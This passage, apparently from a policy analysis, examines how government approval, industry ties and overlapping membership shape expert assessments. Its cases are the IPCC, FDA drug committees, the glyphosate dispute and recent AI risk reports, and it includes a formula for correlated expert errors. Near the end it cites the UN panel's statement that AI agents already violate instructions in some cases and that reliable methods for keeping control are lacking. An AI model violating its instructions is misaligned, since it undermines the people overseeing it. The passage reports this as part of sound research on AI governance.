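The other studies are about what governments want. *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations* (Bayer and Crippa, 2025) found that governments comment most on passages that could bring costs or benefits at home. *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* (Hai, 2025) used records of approval sessions to place countries on a scale based on which draft statements they supported or opposed. The main split was between older industrial powers, such as the United States and Britain, and newer ones, such as China and India. Big polluters argued with each other more than with the countries most vulnerable to warming.

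Hai also found that the big polluters agreed with each other more often when the science was less certain. A plausible reason is that they could all gain from stressing the doubts. When the science was firm, they were left to argue over who should pay. Hai calls this evidence only suggestive, but it is worrying for AI, where much of the science is uncertain. The United States and China are home to the leading AI developers and disagree about most things, yet both might be happy to approve a sentence that describes the evidence of danger as inconclusive. Readers could then mistake the two rivals' shared interest in vagueness for scientific consensus.

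An omission can have effects years later. During the approval of the sixth assessment, Saudi Arabia and India wanted to remove a reference to phasing out fossil fuels, and China proposed milder wording. The final mitigation summary used the term "phase-out" only once, about high-emission facilities. At the UN climate conference in December 2023, its president, from the United Arab Emirates, said there was "no science" behind demands for a fossil fuel phase-out. A spokesperson said he was simply quoting the science.

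Objections don't always succeed. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed a passage on the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit for a given level of warming. *Changing climate change* says the authors had heard that the passage would be controversial and had prepared the chapter with this in mind. It was reportedly the last part of the summary that governments approved. However, the carbon budget rests on a physical relationship, while the Berlin dispute was over a choice of categories. Many findings about AI seem to depend more on categories, such as which systems count as "frontier" or what counts as "substantial" help to a novice.

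### Two designs for AI

In their 2024 paper, Pouget and colleagues favoured two separate reports, which would ease the trade-off between political acceptance and speed. The UN could take its time building consensus among governments, while another body relied on academic experts to report faster on extreme risks. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the proposal, adds that the faster work could feed into the UN's. But governments would have less reason to feel bound by the faster report, even though it would contain the most urgent warnings.

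An Oxford white paper, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), suggested a UN panel that would serve both aims. A council of 40 governments would sit above a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government. The committee would write an annual report, and the council would approve it by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus.

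| Situation | Climate panel | Oxford proposal |
|---|---|---|
| One government opposes a sentence | It can hold up agreement until the session softens or deletes the sentence | It can add a footnote |
| Two-thirds of governments want a change | They also need the other governments' agreement, and the authors check the change against the chapters | They can overrule the experts |
| Slightly more than a third dislike the whole report | They can withhold agreement, as any single government can | They can vote it down |

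The footnotes would probably have kept the Berlin figures in the text. The 13 countries that recorded reservations made up about 7% of the IPCC's members, equivalent to three seats on a council of 40. Other governments may have opposed the figures quietly, but removing them would have taken 27 of the 40 votes. The prospect of being named in a footnote can also deter objections. In 1995 Saudi Arabia objected to a sentence that a contact group had already agreed, then withdrew the objection when it faced being the only country named in a footnote.

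Under the proposal, 27 governments could insert a false or misleading sentence over the experts' objections. The IPCC's procedure mostly avoids this danger because authors can point to the chapter and refuse, so the usual damage there is omission or vagueness. Omissions are bad, but a politically chosen finding under the experts' names would be worse. The council's power to reject the report also matters more than it seems, because fourteen governments could threaten to block publication of the final version unless the experts changed the text, even though they could not change it by vote themselves. Morse and colleagues do not set out what would happen if the vote failed.

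The rules proposed by Morse and colleagues limit the number of company experts more strictly than their influence. An industry council of large and small firms would discuss the working draft at least three times a year, and could add a footnote only if its members were unanimous. Such footnotes would probably be rare, since developers and their customers often want different things. Each working group could have at most three experts with ties to industry or civil society, so a campaigner would take a place that a company scientist might have had. But the groups would decide by consensus, which could let one of those three hold up a sentence. Morse and colleagues would have the groups include all credible positions, but this would help only if the members could agree on which positions were credible.

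The UN did not adopt the proposed government council or the proposed cap on industry ties. The nominees to the International AI Safety Report have something like the proposed footnotes, but they do not have a vote.

### Whether approval is worth it for AI

Approval gives a report standing that experts can't give it on their own. A government that has agreed to a sentence finds it harder to call it biased, and delegates who have argued over a finding for three days come to understand it. But the effect has limits. At the 2018 climate conference, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" an IPCC special report whose summary governments had already approved. A right to add footnotes would not have won American support for the UN's AI panel either, because the United States objected to the panel's existence.

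The approval session takes a week or two out of a cycle of several years, and most of the rest is spent on writing and review. An annual AI report could fit in a one-week session. Preparation would be harder, because delegates need staff who can read the chapters and form a view. In an IPCC survey, six of the 19 developing and transition countries that replied had reviewed none of the reports from two assessments. With a new text every year, the best-staffed governments would dominate even more, and for AI those are mostly the governments with large AI companies.

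Government approval probably reduces candour more in reports on AI than in reports on climate, because uncertain evidence gives delegates more room to weaken a sentence without contradicting anyone. The best protection is a published expert text that governments cannot edit, such as the IPCC's chapters. Morse and colleagues propose that the working groups release preliminary drafts before the council votes on the annual report. Readers could then compare the drafts with the final report to see what governments had changed.

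## Medicines and chemicals: measured effects of financial ties and evidence rules

The climate panel's records let researchers measure governments' influence. The best measurements of money's influence come from medicine, because committees that advise on drugs hold votes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts whether a drug works, how safe it is and whether to approve it. The agency makes the final decision, but it records the votes and checks members' ties to the companies involved.

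### Votes on drug committees

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members, cast at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011, with the financial interests the members had reported. Among members with ties only to the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review, the odds of voting in its favour were 1.49 times those of members with no ties. Among members who sat on advisory boards for the sponsor alone, the odds were almost five times those of members with no ties. The Incidental Economist's *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) gives the same results as probabilities of a vote for the sponsor: 52% for members overall, 63% for those tied only to the sponsor and 84% for those on its advisory boards.

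Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not vote significantly differently from members with none. Perhaps someone with several clients has less reason to please any one of them. But the published p-value implies that these members' odds could plausibly be from about 0.8 to 1.75 times those of members without ties. That range includes 1.49, so the study can't show that several ties are safer than one. The advisory board result is even less precise, with a plausible range from about 1.6 to 15.

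*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2016) attributes its new result to a much larger dataset than those of two earlier studies, which had found no statistically significant link. In a later paper based on 21 years of votes, Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, addressed the objection that companies hire doctors who already like their drugs. She compared each member's votes at meetings where the member had a tie to the sponsor with the same member's votes at meetings without one. This was possible because a person may have a tie at one meeting and none at the next, depending on when the FDA schedules each drug.

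An abstract in the American Economic Association's *Expertise, Regulatory Incentives, and Oversight in Health Care* (2026) reports that a financial tie to the sponsor made a favourable vote 15 percentage points more likely. Ties to competitors made no difference. The effect was mostly in votes on questions other than approval, such as safety after a drug is on sale. Those questions may leave more room for judgement. If so, financial ties could also influence AI reports, where nearly every question requires judgement.

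Other studies have found weaker evidence that financial ties affect votes. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found only a weak link between ties and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval. Members' expertise and other characteristics predicted their votes better than financial ties did. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand) reviewed 18 studies and called the evidence on members' votes mixed.

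It is also unclear how often ties change a committee's decision. Kanter found that a favourable majority became more likely as the share of members with ties to the sponsor rose. But *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) described research that found little practical effect on outcomes. Both findings could be right. If a tie makes one member of a 12-person committee 15 percentage points more likely to vote in favour, the sponsor gains 0.15 of a vote on average, which can change the decision only when the vote is close.

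### The studies that panels receive

Even a panel whose members have no financial ties reads studies that companies paid for. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would.

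Company-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), and their conclusions matched their results less often. An expert who reads only the conclusion of a company's paper may therefore get a better impression than the data justify.

Standard quality checks would not have caught this bias. Company studies did as well as the others on most of them, and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets the drug. Companies may make favourable choices that these checks don't cover, such as testing a drug against a weak competing drug. They may also mainly fund trials they expect to succeed, which would produce the same pattern without misconduct.

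Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on whether products worked as moderate in quality and the evidence on overall conclusions as low. The findings on harms are the closest parallel to AI risk, but only four papers dealt with harms, and their combined estimate (1.37, with an interval of 0.64 to 2.93) is too imprecise to be much use.

### Glyphosate: two agencies and two sets of studies

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". European regulators disagreed later that year. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded in 2016 that glyphosate was "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" at the doses relevant to its assessment.

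*How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions* (Benbrook, 2019) compares the tests that the EPA and IARC used to judge whether glyphosate damages DNA, which is one way a chemical can cause cancer. IARC relied mostly on published, peer-reviewed work, while the EPA relied mostly on unpublished tests that manufacturers had commissioned for regulators. The EPA cited 51 of the 118 tests in IARC's main tables and gave little weight to 24 of those 51. It also considered 109 company tests that IARC did not.

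The table shows how many tests found damage. The last row, calculated from Benbrook's counts, covers only one kind of test, which looks for signs of broken chromosomes in live mammals.

| What the researchers tested | Company tests finding damage | Published tests finding damage |
|---|---|---|
| Pure glyphosate | 1 of 52 | 35 of 52 |
| Commercial weedkillers containing glyphosate | 0 of 43 | 49 of 65 |
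| Either, in the live-mammal test only | 1 of 29 | 9 of 19 |

The last row matters because more than half of the company tests used bacteria, in which glyphosate almost never shows an effect. Companies could have lowered their overall rate of positive results just by repeating a cheap test they expected to be negative. But the gap is still large when both sides use the same kind of test, so the choice of test can't fully explain it.

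Differences in interpretation may be part of the explanation. Researchers in company studies sometimes find damage but classify the test as negative, for example because the dose was excessive. That may be sound toxicology or just convenient for the company. Academics, meanwhile, have less reason to publish a test that finds no damage. Benbrook lists 27 studies that appeared after the ones the agencies had reviewed, and 26 reported some damage. That could mean that the effect is real or that negative results rarely reach a journal.

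Regulators' rules also favour company tests. *Novel strategies and new tools to curtail the health effects of pesticides*, a commentary that Benbrook co-wrote, says regulators usually give little weight to studies that don't follow *Good Laboratory Practice*, a set of standards meant to make laboratory work consistent. IARC's preference for public research pushed its experts the other way, so in both cases the rules largely determined which evidence counted before any expert weighed a study.

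### Different questions, and ties on both sides

The agencies were also answering different questions. IARC assesses hazard, or whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while regulators assess risk, or how likely it is to do so at the doses people receive. The EPA concentrated on traces of pure glyphosate in food. IARC also considered farm workers and others with heavy exposure to commercial weedkillers, which contain additional chemicals. Benbrook thinks IARC would probably not have chosen the "probably carcinogenic" category if it had limited itself to the exposures the EPA concentrated on. The editors of the journal that published his paper considered both kinds of exposure relevant, according to FERN's *Untangling the cancer risks of glyphosate*.

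This doesn't fully reconcile them, because experts also disagreed about the same evidence. *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues, 2017), which defended the European assessment, said that IARC and the EU had used the same studies of cancer in people. IARC saw "limited evidence" of a link, while the EU assessors found the results too contradictory to support even that conclusion.

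The EU assessors had also read companies' full reports on animal tests, whereas IARC had only summaries by the EPA and a UN body. In the full reports, the assessors found mostly negative results, with a few inconsistent positive ones at very high doses. The preference for public evidence therefore left IARC's experts knowing less about some of the most relevant experiments.

Each side has accused the other of financial ties. Benbrook has been an expert witness since 2016 for people suing over glyphosate. He disclosed this in his paper and wrote that the lawyers had no role in it. He also published his tables, so readers can check his counts. Christopher Portier, who advised IARC's panel without a vote, became a paid consultant to plaintiffs' lawyers soon after its decision. Alan Boobis, who chaired a UN meeting that found glyphosate in food unlikely to cause cancer, held a post at an institute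 that had received money from Monsanto, which developed the weedkiller.

Monsanto also commissioned several reviews of glyphosate's safety. SEJ's *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a “Ghost Writer”* (2026) summarises a Mother Jones report about another paper, an influential 2013 article. According to an internal memo, the EPA had known for nearly a decade that Monsanto had ghostwritten the article but kept relying on it without telling the public. Checking panel members for conflicts of interest would not have revealed this, because the hidden tie was to the article.

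None of these ties shows that money caused the agencies to disagree. The agencies used such different evidence and addressed such different questions that two panels of completely independent experts might well have disagreed too.

The choice of evidence had large consequences. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled seven to two for Monsanto, restricting thousands of lawsuits over cancer warnings. Democracy Now!'s *Bayer/Monsanto Wins Roundup Case as Supreme Court Blocks Suit* (2026) reports that the ruling depended on the EPA's finding of no cancer risk. Gillam's *EPA and HHS Teaming Up on Expanded Review of Glyphosate Weedkiller Safety* (2026) reports that US officials have since expanded their review of glyphosate. Scientists still disagree about whether glyphosate causes cancer, as PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026) noted on 5 December.

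### What carries over to AI

The closest medical parallel to an AI report is a written review, because the writers of an AI report choose what to discuss and how to phrase it, whereas drug committees answer set questions about one product. *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports*, a 2020 Cochrane review by Nejstgaard and colleagues, combined studies of treatment guidelines, committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews. Documents whose authors had financial conflicts were 1.26 times as likely as other documents to favour the product (confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44).

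That is about the same size as the sponsorship effect, but the evidence is weaker. None of the four kinds of document showed a clear effect by itself, and the researchers had not planned the combined analysis in advance. In most of the studies, the documents with and without conflicts may have differed in other ways, such as which drugs they covered.

Nejstgaard and colleagues also found one study of a tie unrelated to company money. Guidelines with radiologists among their authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine breast cancer screening. The study covered only 12 guidelines, so the difference could easily be due to chance, and radiologists may know more about screening. But AI assessments face the same problem when people who have spent their careers on catastrophic risk write the chapter about it.

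Kanter's finding that ties to competitors are harmless probably doesn't apply to most AI reports. A drug company has no reason to want a rival's drug approved, so an adviser with ties to that company has no reason to vote for the drug. Google and OpenAI compete for customers, but both may benefit if a report plays down the need for regulation. An employee of one could therefore favour the other without meaning to. The finding fits better where a report compares models from different companies.

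The direction of bias is also harder to predict for AI than for pesticides. Pesticide makers want tests to find no harm. An AI developer may want to play down a danger, but it can also benefit from evidence that its model can do expert biology or break into networks, because that evidence shows how capable the model is. Report writers therefore can't assume that a developer's results understate the risk, and they need to ask what the company gained from publishing each one.

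The largest difference is access to evidence. Pesticide regulators can demand specified tests and read the full reports. Most writers of AI risk reports can do neither, so they must rely partly on company results they can't check. The International AI Safety Report marks company documents with asterisks, but a table comparing company and independent results on the same question, like Benbrook's, would be more informative.

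### Disclosure, recusal and exclusion

Disclosure is the easiest remedy and keeps experts on the panel, but there is little sign that it makes them less biased. The members in Pham-Kanter's study had told the FDA about their ties, and those tied only to the sponsor still voted differently. Gentilini and colleagues found a stronger pattern among members of the public who speak at committee meetings. The odds of favourable testimony were three to six times as high for speakers with financial conflicts as for those without.

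Disclosing a financial tie could still help if listeners adjusted for it, but they may not adjust enough. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore ran an experiment in which advisers helped strangers estimate the value of jars of coins. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. These advisers exaggerated more if they had to disclose this incentive, and the strangers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. The effect may be smaller on an AI panel, where the task is different and members have reputations to protect.

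Experts are also poor judges of how their own ties affect them. The Incidental Economist cites a survey in which more than 60% of trainee doctors said that gifts could not influence them, but only 16% believed the same of their colleagues. This is a good reason to make panel members declare all their interests, not just conflicts. The UN requires members of its AI panel to declare only conflicts.

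Rules on financial ties that were written for scientists can also miss the ties of other committee members. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied 234 FDA committee meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group funded by drug companies. At 11%, the group had received money from the sponsor of the product under review. The representatives often didn't disclose these affiliations at the meeting. Some civil society reviewers of AI reports could have similar ties, which a list of their organisations' names would not show.

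The best argument for public disclosure may be that it lets outsiders find out whether financial ties matter. Pham-Kanter could not have done her study without records of votes and interests, and the International AI Safety Report has no such public records.

GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) examined 17 meetings on opioids between June 2018 and May 2025. Of 496 invitations to members, 15 (about 3%) ended in recusal, meaning that the member stepped aside because their interests were at stake. The FDA let one member take part despite a financial conflict, and seven despite ties that could make them look biased. The agency publishes the financial waivers but not the other permissions. It has also not issued the guidance on financial conflicts that a law required more than 13 years ago, so the public can't judge whether it treats members consistently.

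Recusal works well for a drug committee because the next meeting will probably be about another company. A Google employee working on an AI report can't withdraw every time it mentions Google, but could stay out of drafting and approving the passages about Google's models and safety policies. Other members would have to write those passages with less inside knowledge, though they could still ask the employee questions.

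The EU has tried to remove conflicts of interest altogether by barring experts with current ties to AI providers. Evidence from medicine suggests that exclusion can have drawbacks. Cooper and Golec studied a law that in effect kept FDA advisers with conflicts off the committees. Afterward, the average member's expertise fell sharply and votes for approval became more common. If ties to companies had been driving approvals, one would expect those votes to become less common. Less expert members may have been less able to spot a drug's weaknesses. The FDA may also have sent the committees different kinds of drugs, so the study doesn't prove that exclusion backfired.

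Changing a committee's membership may also matter less than how its members deliberate. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) modelled FDA committees using transcripts of their meetings and found that deliberation made decisions significantly more accurate, while changes in membership did not consistently improve outcomes.

Kanter favours making industry ties public and removing people selectively over a general ban. That seems right for AI too, where a ban would lose more expertise because companies employ so many of the people who understand the newest systems. IARC has a useful middle option, the "invited specialist", who can share knowledge with a panel but can't draft its key text or vote on its conclusions. Portier had this role in 2015. On the UN's AI panel, a Sberbank employee in the same role could have answered questions about GigaChat without any say in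 how the report described it. Companies that review drafts of the International AI Safety Report are in a similar position, except that their comments are secret.

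## The same experts in several reports

The main reports on AI risk mostly agree that progress is rapid, tests are immature, and developers know far more about their models than outsiders do. IARC and the EPA, by contrast, relied on largely different studies of glyphosate and disagreed. An official who reads the same warning in the International AI Safety Report, the California report and the UN report has fewer than three independent confirmations of it, because the reports share some contributors and the later ones drew partly on the earlier one.

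### Thirty-three shared names

The table lists everyone with a named role in at least two of five projects: the International AI Safety Report (both full editions), the UN panel, the California report, the EU's scientific panel and the EU's Code of Practice. *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) names the Code's 13 chairs and vice-chairs. "2025" marks people who contributed to the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report but not the second.

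| Person | Safety Report | UN panel | California report | EU panel | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair | Co-chair | Reviewer | Member | Chair |
| Markus Anderljung | Informal reviewer | | Reviewer | Member | Vice-chair |
| Rishi Bommasani | Writer | | Lead writer | | Vice-chair |
| Miles Brundage | Informal reviewer | | Reviewer | Member | |
| Balaraman Ravindran | Nominee (India) | Member | | | |
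| Teresa Ludermir | Senior adviser | Member | | | |
| Bernhard Schölkopf | Senior adviser | Member | | | |
| Hoda Heidari | Writer, 2025 | Member | | | |
| Amandeep Singh Gill | Nominee (UN) | Secretariat coordinator | | | |
| Scott Singer | Writer | | Lead writer | | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Informal reviewer | | Co-lead | | |
| Elena Cryst | Informal reviewer | | Writer | | |
| Deborah Raji | Writer, 2025 | | Writer | | |
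| Percy Liang | Senior adviser, 2025 | | Senior adviser | | |
| Dawn Song | Senior adviser, 2025 | | Senior adviser | | |
| Jessica Newman | Writer | | Reviewer | | |
| Arvind Narayanan | Senior adviser | | Reviewer | | |
| David Evan Harris | Informal reviewer | | Reviewer | | |
| Helen Toner | Informal reviewer | | Reviewer | | |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Informal reviewer | | | Chair | |
| Maksym Andriushchenko | Chapter lead | | | Member | |
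| Charlotte Stix | Writer | | | Member | |
| Fredrik Heintz | Senior adviser | | | Member | |
| Adam Gleave | Informal reviewer | | | Member | |
| José Hernández-Orallo | Informal reviewer | | | Member | |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Informal reviewer | | | Member | |
| Mantas Mazeika | Writer, 2025 | | | Member | |
| Nuria Oliver | Nominee (Spain) | | | | Co-chair |
| Daniel Privitera | Adviser to the chair | | | | Vice-chair |
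| Marietje Schaake | Senior adviser | | | | Chair |
| Anka Reuel | | | Writer | | Vice-chair |
| Matthias Samwald | | | | Member | Chair |
| Céline Castets-Renard | | | | Member | Vice-chair |

Thirty of the 33 experts have had a role in the International AI Safety Report, and only Bengio has had one in all five projects. A computer search would miss some of these matches. For example, Cuéllar appears among the informal reviewers as "Tino", and the California report misspells Anderljung's name.

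The overlaps vary a lot in importance. Ten of the 30 were informal reviewers, who may have read only one section. Ó hÉigeartaigh was one of them, so his role as chair of the EU panel is a weak link between the two bodies. Bommasani and Singer are a much stronger link, since they were the California report's lead writers and also wrote for the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

The Code's third working group also overlapped closely with the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio chaired the group, and one of his vice-chairs was Privitera, the lead writer of the report's 2025 edition. The other, Nitarshan Rajkumar, is thanked in that edition. Euronews (2024) reported the Code appointments on 30 September 2024, about two months before writing of the 2025 edition ended. During that time, Bengio and Privitera were finishing an assessment that had to avoid policy recommendations while also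 drafting rules for companies. Experience of one job may have helped with the other, but it is probably harder to doubt the evidence for a safeguard after writing that safeguard into a code.

Of the other groups, the UN panel overlaps least with the International AI Safety Report. Five of its 40 members have had a role in that report, compared with 11 of the EU panel's 60 members and 14 of California's 47 authors and reviewers. Bengio leads both international reports but has the final say over only one.

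The table also leaves out people who work closely together. Liming Zhu, Australia's nominee to the International AI Safety Report, and Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, are both research directors at Australia's national science agency. The UN report cites an article they co-wrote on human oversight.

### How the "evidence dilemma" spread

The phrase "evidence dilemma" appears in four reports published within 18 months. In the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, it describes the choice officials face when AI improves faster than research on its risks. They can act on limited evidence and risk adopting measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, or wait for better evidence and risk acting too late if capabilities leap suddenly.

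In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues quoted this passage at length in the California report. They then used the gaps in the evidence to argue for more transparency, access for outside researchers and a system for reporting harm. They said that they "build directly upon" the international report, which they called a high-quality effort by 96 independent experts. They didn't mention there that four of them (Bommasani, Liang, Raji and Song) were among the 96.

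The stated aim of the February 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, is to help officials with the "evidence dilemma". That July, the UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs, used the phrase three times in its own report. The executive summary and the section on measuring AI give no source for it, but the chapter on governance cites the February report.

The dilemma also became more one-sided as it spread, with the danger of regulating something harmless almost disappearing. The 2025 version included the possibility that early measures would be unnecessary. The executive summary of the 2026 edition mentions only that officials could entrench ineffective ones. The United Nations executive summary mentions only that evidence may arrive too late, though the governance chapter adds that decisions made now would have "insufficient scientific grounding".

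This can happen without anyone intending it, because summaries leave things out. But an official who treats repetition as confirmation would be most confident in the version that gives the fewest reasons for caution.

The idea has better support than this history suggests. In 1980 the British academic David Collingridge described much the same problem. He argued that a technology's harms are hard to foresee while the technology is still easy to change, and that by the time the harms are clear, changing it has become difficult. He didn't get this from a report on AI, so his account supports the idea more strongly than another use of the phrase by people who had read the 2025 edition.

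The UN panel also relied on the International AI Safety Report in its chapters on particular domains. Each of these seven chapters opens with a "main takeaway", and two of the takeaways cite the report's 2026 edition.

Reports written by different people can also rely on the same evidence. Bommasani and colleagues noted that Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Bengio and colleagues listed similar decisions by several companies among the key developments in their report. Both groups relied on what developers had said about their own models, so even two teams with no members in common could have repeated the same company's mistake.

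### How much a correlated expert adds

A formula shows how shared errors reduce the value of a large panel. Suppose *n* equally accurate experts estimate the same quantity, and any two experts' errors have correlation *r*. An *r* of 0 means that knowing one expert's error doesn't help predict another's, and an *r* of 1 means that they all make the same error.

Let *v* be the variance of a single expert's error, a measure of how widely it tends to range. The average of all *n* estimates then has an error variance of *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* experts with unrelated errors has a variance of *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts to which the panel is equivalent:

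*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For 40 experts and an *r* of 0.3, this is 40 divided by 12.7, or about 3. The table gives the result for other values.

| Correlation between errors | 40 experts are worth | 100 experts are worth | Upper limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100 | None |
| 0.05 | 13.6 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

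Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the more general problem, in which sources can differ in accuracy and in how closely their errors are related. They found that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of adding another source can fall very quickly. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), an article on what one more correlated expert adds, calls their result "surprising" in its subtitle.

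The 0.3 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured *r* for any of these panels. People can estimate correlations by judgement. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) reports experiments in which experience, training and averaging several methods each improved such estimates somewhat. But to measure *r* properly, researchers would need panel members' separate answers to many questions whose correct answers later became known.

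There is some evidence that *r* is above zero. Bengio says he was one of many experts who had not expected OpenAI's o3 result so soon. The UN panel writes that AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad significantly earlier than many experts had predicted. In both cases, many experts were wrong in the same direction. They underestimated AI, so shared errors don't necessarily make a report too alarming.

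The formula also simplifies how a panel works, because the UN panel's 40 members don't all estimate one number. Guterres chose one of them for her expertise in children's rights, for example, not for her views on cyberattacks. Each working group has about six members on average. If *r* is 0.3, six experts are equivalent to 2.4 independent ones, and adding 34 more of the same kind would raise that by less than one. For any single finding, the differences among members probably matter more than the number of members.

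### Reasons to share members

The best defence of overlapping membership is that the reports may agree because the evidence is good. The formula is about errors, and experts who are all correct share none. Anyone can look up a model's score on a public test, so it hardly matters if the same person reports it twice. Overlap matters much more for subjects such as loss of control, where the evidence is thin and experts have to rely on judgement.

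Another defence is that few people understand the newest systems well enough to assess them. This is partly true, although the UN had more than 2,600 applicants for 40 seats. But even a less accurate outsider can be more useful than another expert from the same circle. Suppose an expert's estimate of some risk is typically off by 10 points. Averaging it with the estimate of an equally accurate colleague, whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with hers, reduces the typical error to about 9.5. Averaging it instead with the estimate of an outsider who is typically off by 14 points, but whose errors are unrelated to hers, reduces it to about 8.6. The advantage would disappear if the outsider were much less accurate than that.

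Experts who work on several reports can also carry good methods from one to another. Bommasani and colleagues advise California's officials to focus on marginal risk, or what AI adds to existing dangers. Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others had already argued for this approach in a 2024 paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Bommasani and Kapoor also wrote for the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*. The idea came from sceptics, so overlap can spread their views as well as the concerns of people who fear a catastrophe.

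Useful practices don't always carry over from one report to another. The UN panel adopted the phrase "evidence dilemma" but not the asterisks that mark company documents, even though Bengio leads both projects. As nominees to the other report, Gill and Ravindran could have requested dissenting notes there, but the UN panel has printed none.

Reports with the same leaders don't always have the same findings. The 2026 International AI Safety Report says that current systems cannot yet pose a risk of loss of control. The UN executive summary, published five months later, doesn't repeat this. It warns instead that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that AI agents already violate instructions in some cases. The two statements are compatible, and AI had improved in the meantime, but an official who read only one could get a very different impression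 from an official who read only the other.

### Separate teams and deliberate disagreement

The easiest improvement would be for each report to list its contributors' roles in the others and to mark citations of any report that its own members helped to write. Writers could also cite the original research more often. For example, the UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report for the Olympiad result, although the result had been public for almost a year.

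A more ambitious approach would be to have two teams write the same chapter from the same studies without seeing each other's drafts. If 40 experts formed two teams of 20, with a correlation of 0.3 within each team and none between them, they would be worth about six independent experts, instead of about three as a single panel with the same correlation throughout. The second team would have to come from a different research community, because two random halves of an existing panel would share assumptions. Even then, both teams would depend on the same company documents, so the real gain would be smaller.

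Comparing the two drafts would be useful even if the teams disagreed, because both would have read the same studies and readers could see which findings depended on the writers' judgement. A second team for a whole report would be expensive and could delay it, but a second team for just the chapter on loss of control might need only a few people.

Chapter authors could also be chosen because they disagree. In what psychologists call adversarial collaboration, opponents write together and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. For instance, Bengio and Narayanan could each state what they expect AI agents to do over the next two years and which result would prove them wrong. The UK government rules already call for an account of where and why experts disagree. If the authors signed their predictions, a later edition could check them, and after enough editions somebody could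 begin to estimate *r*.

This method could make a fringe view look as well supported as a common one, so the chapter would also need to report roughly how many experts hold each position. The chair could also weaken the exercise by choosing a poor advocate for the side he disagrees with. Letting each side choose its own author would be safer.
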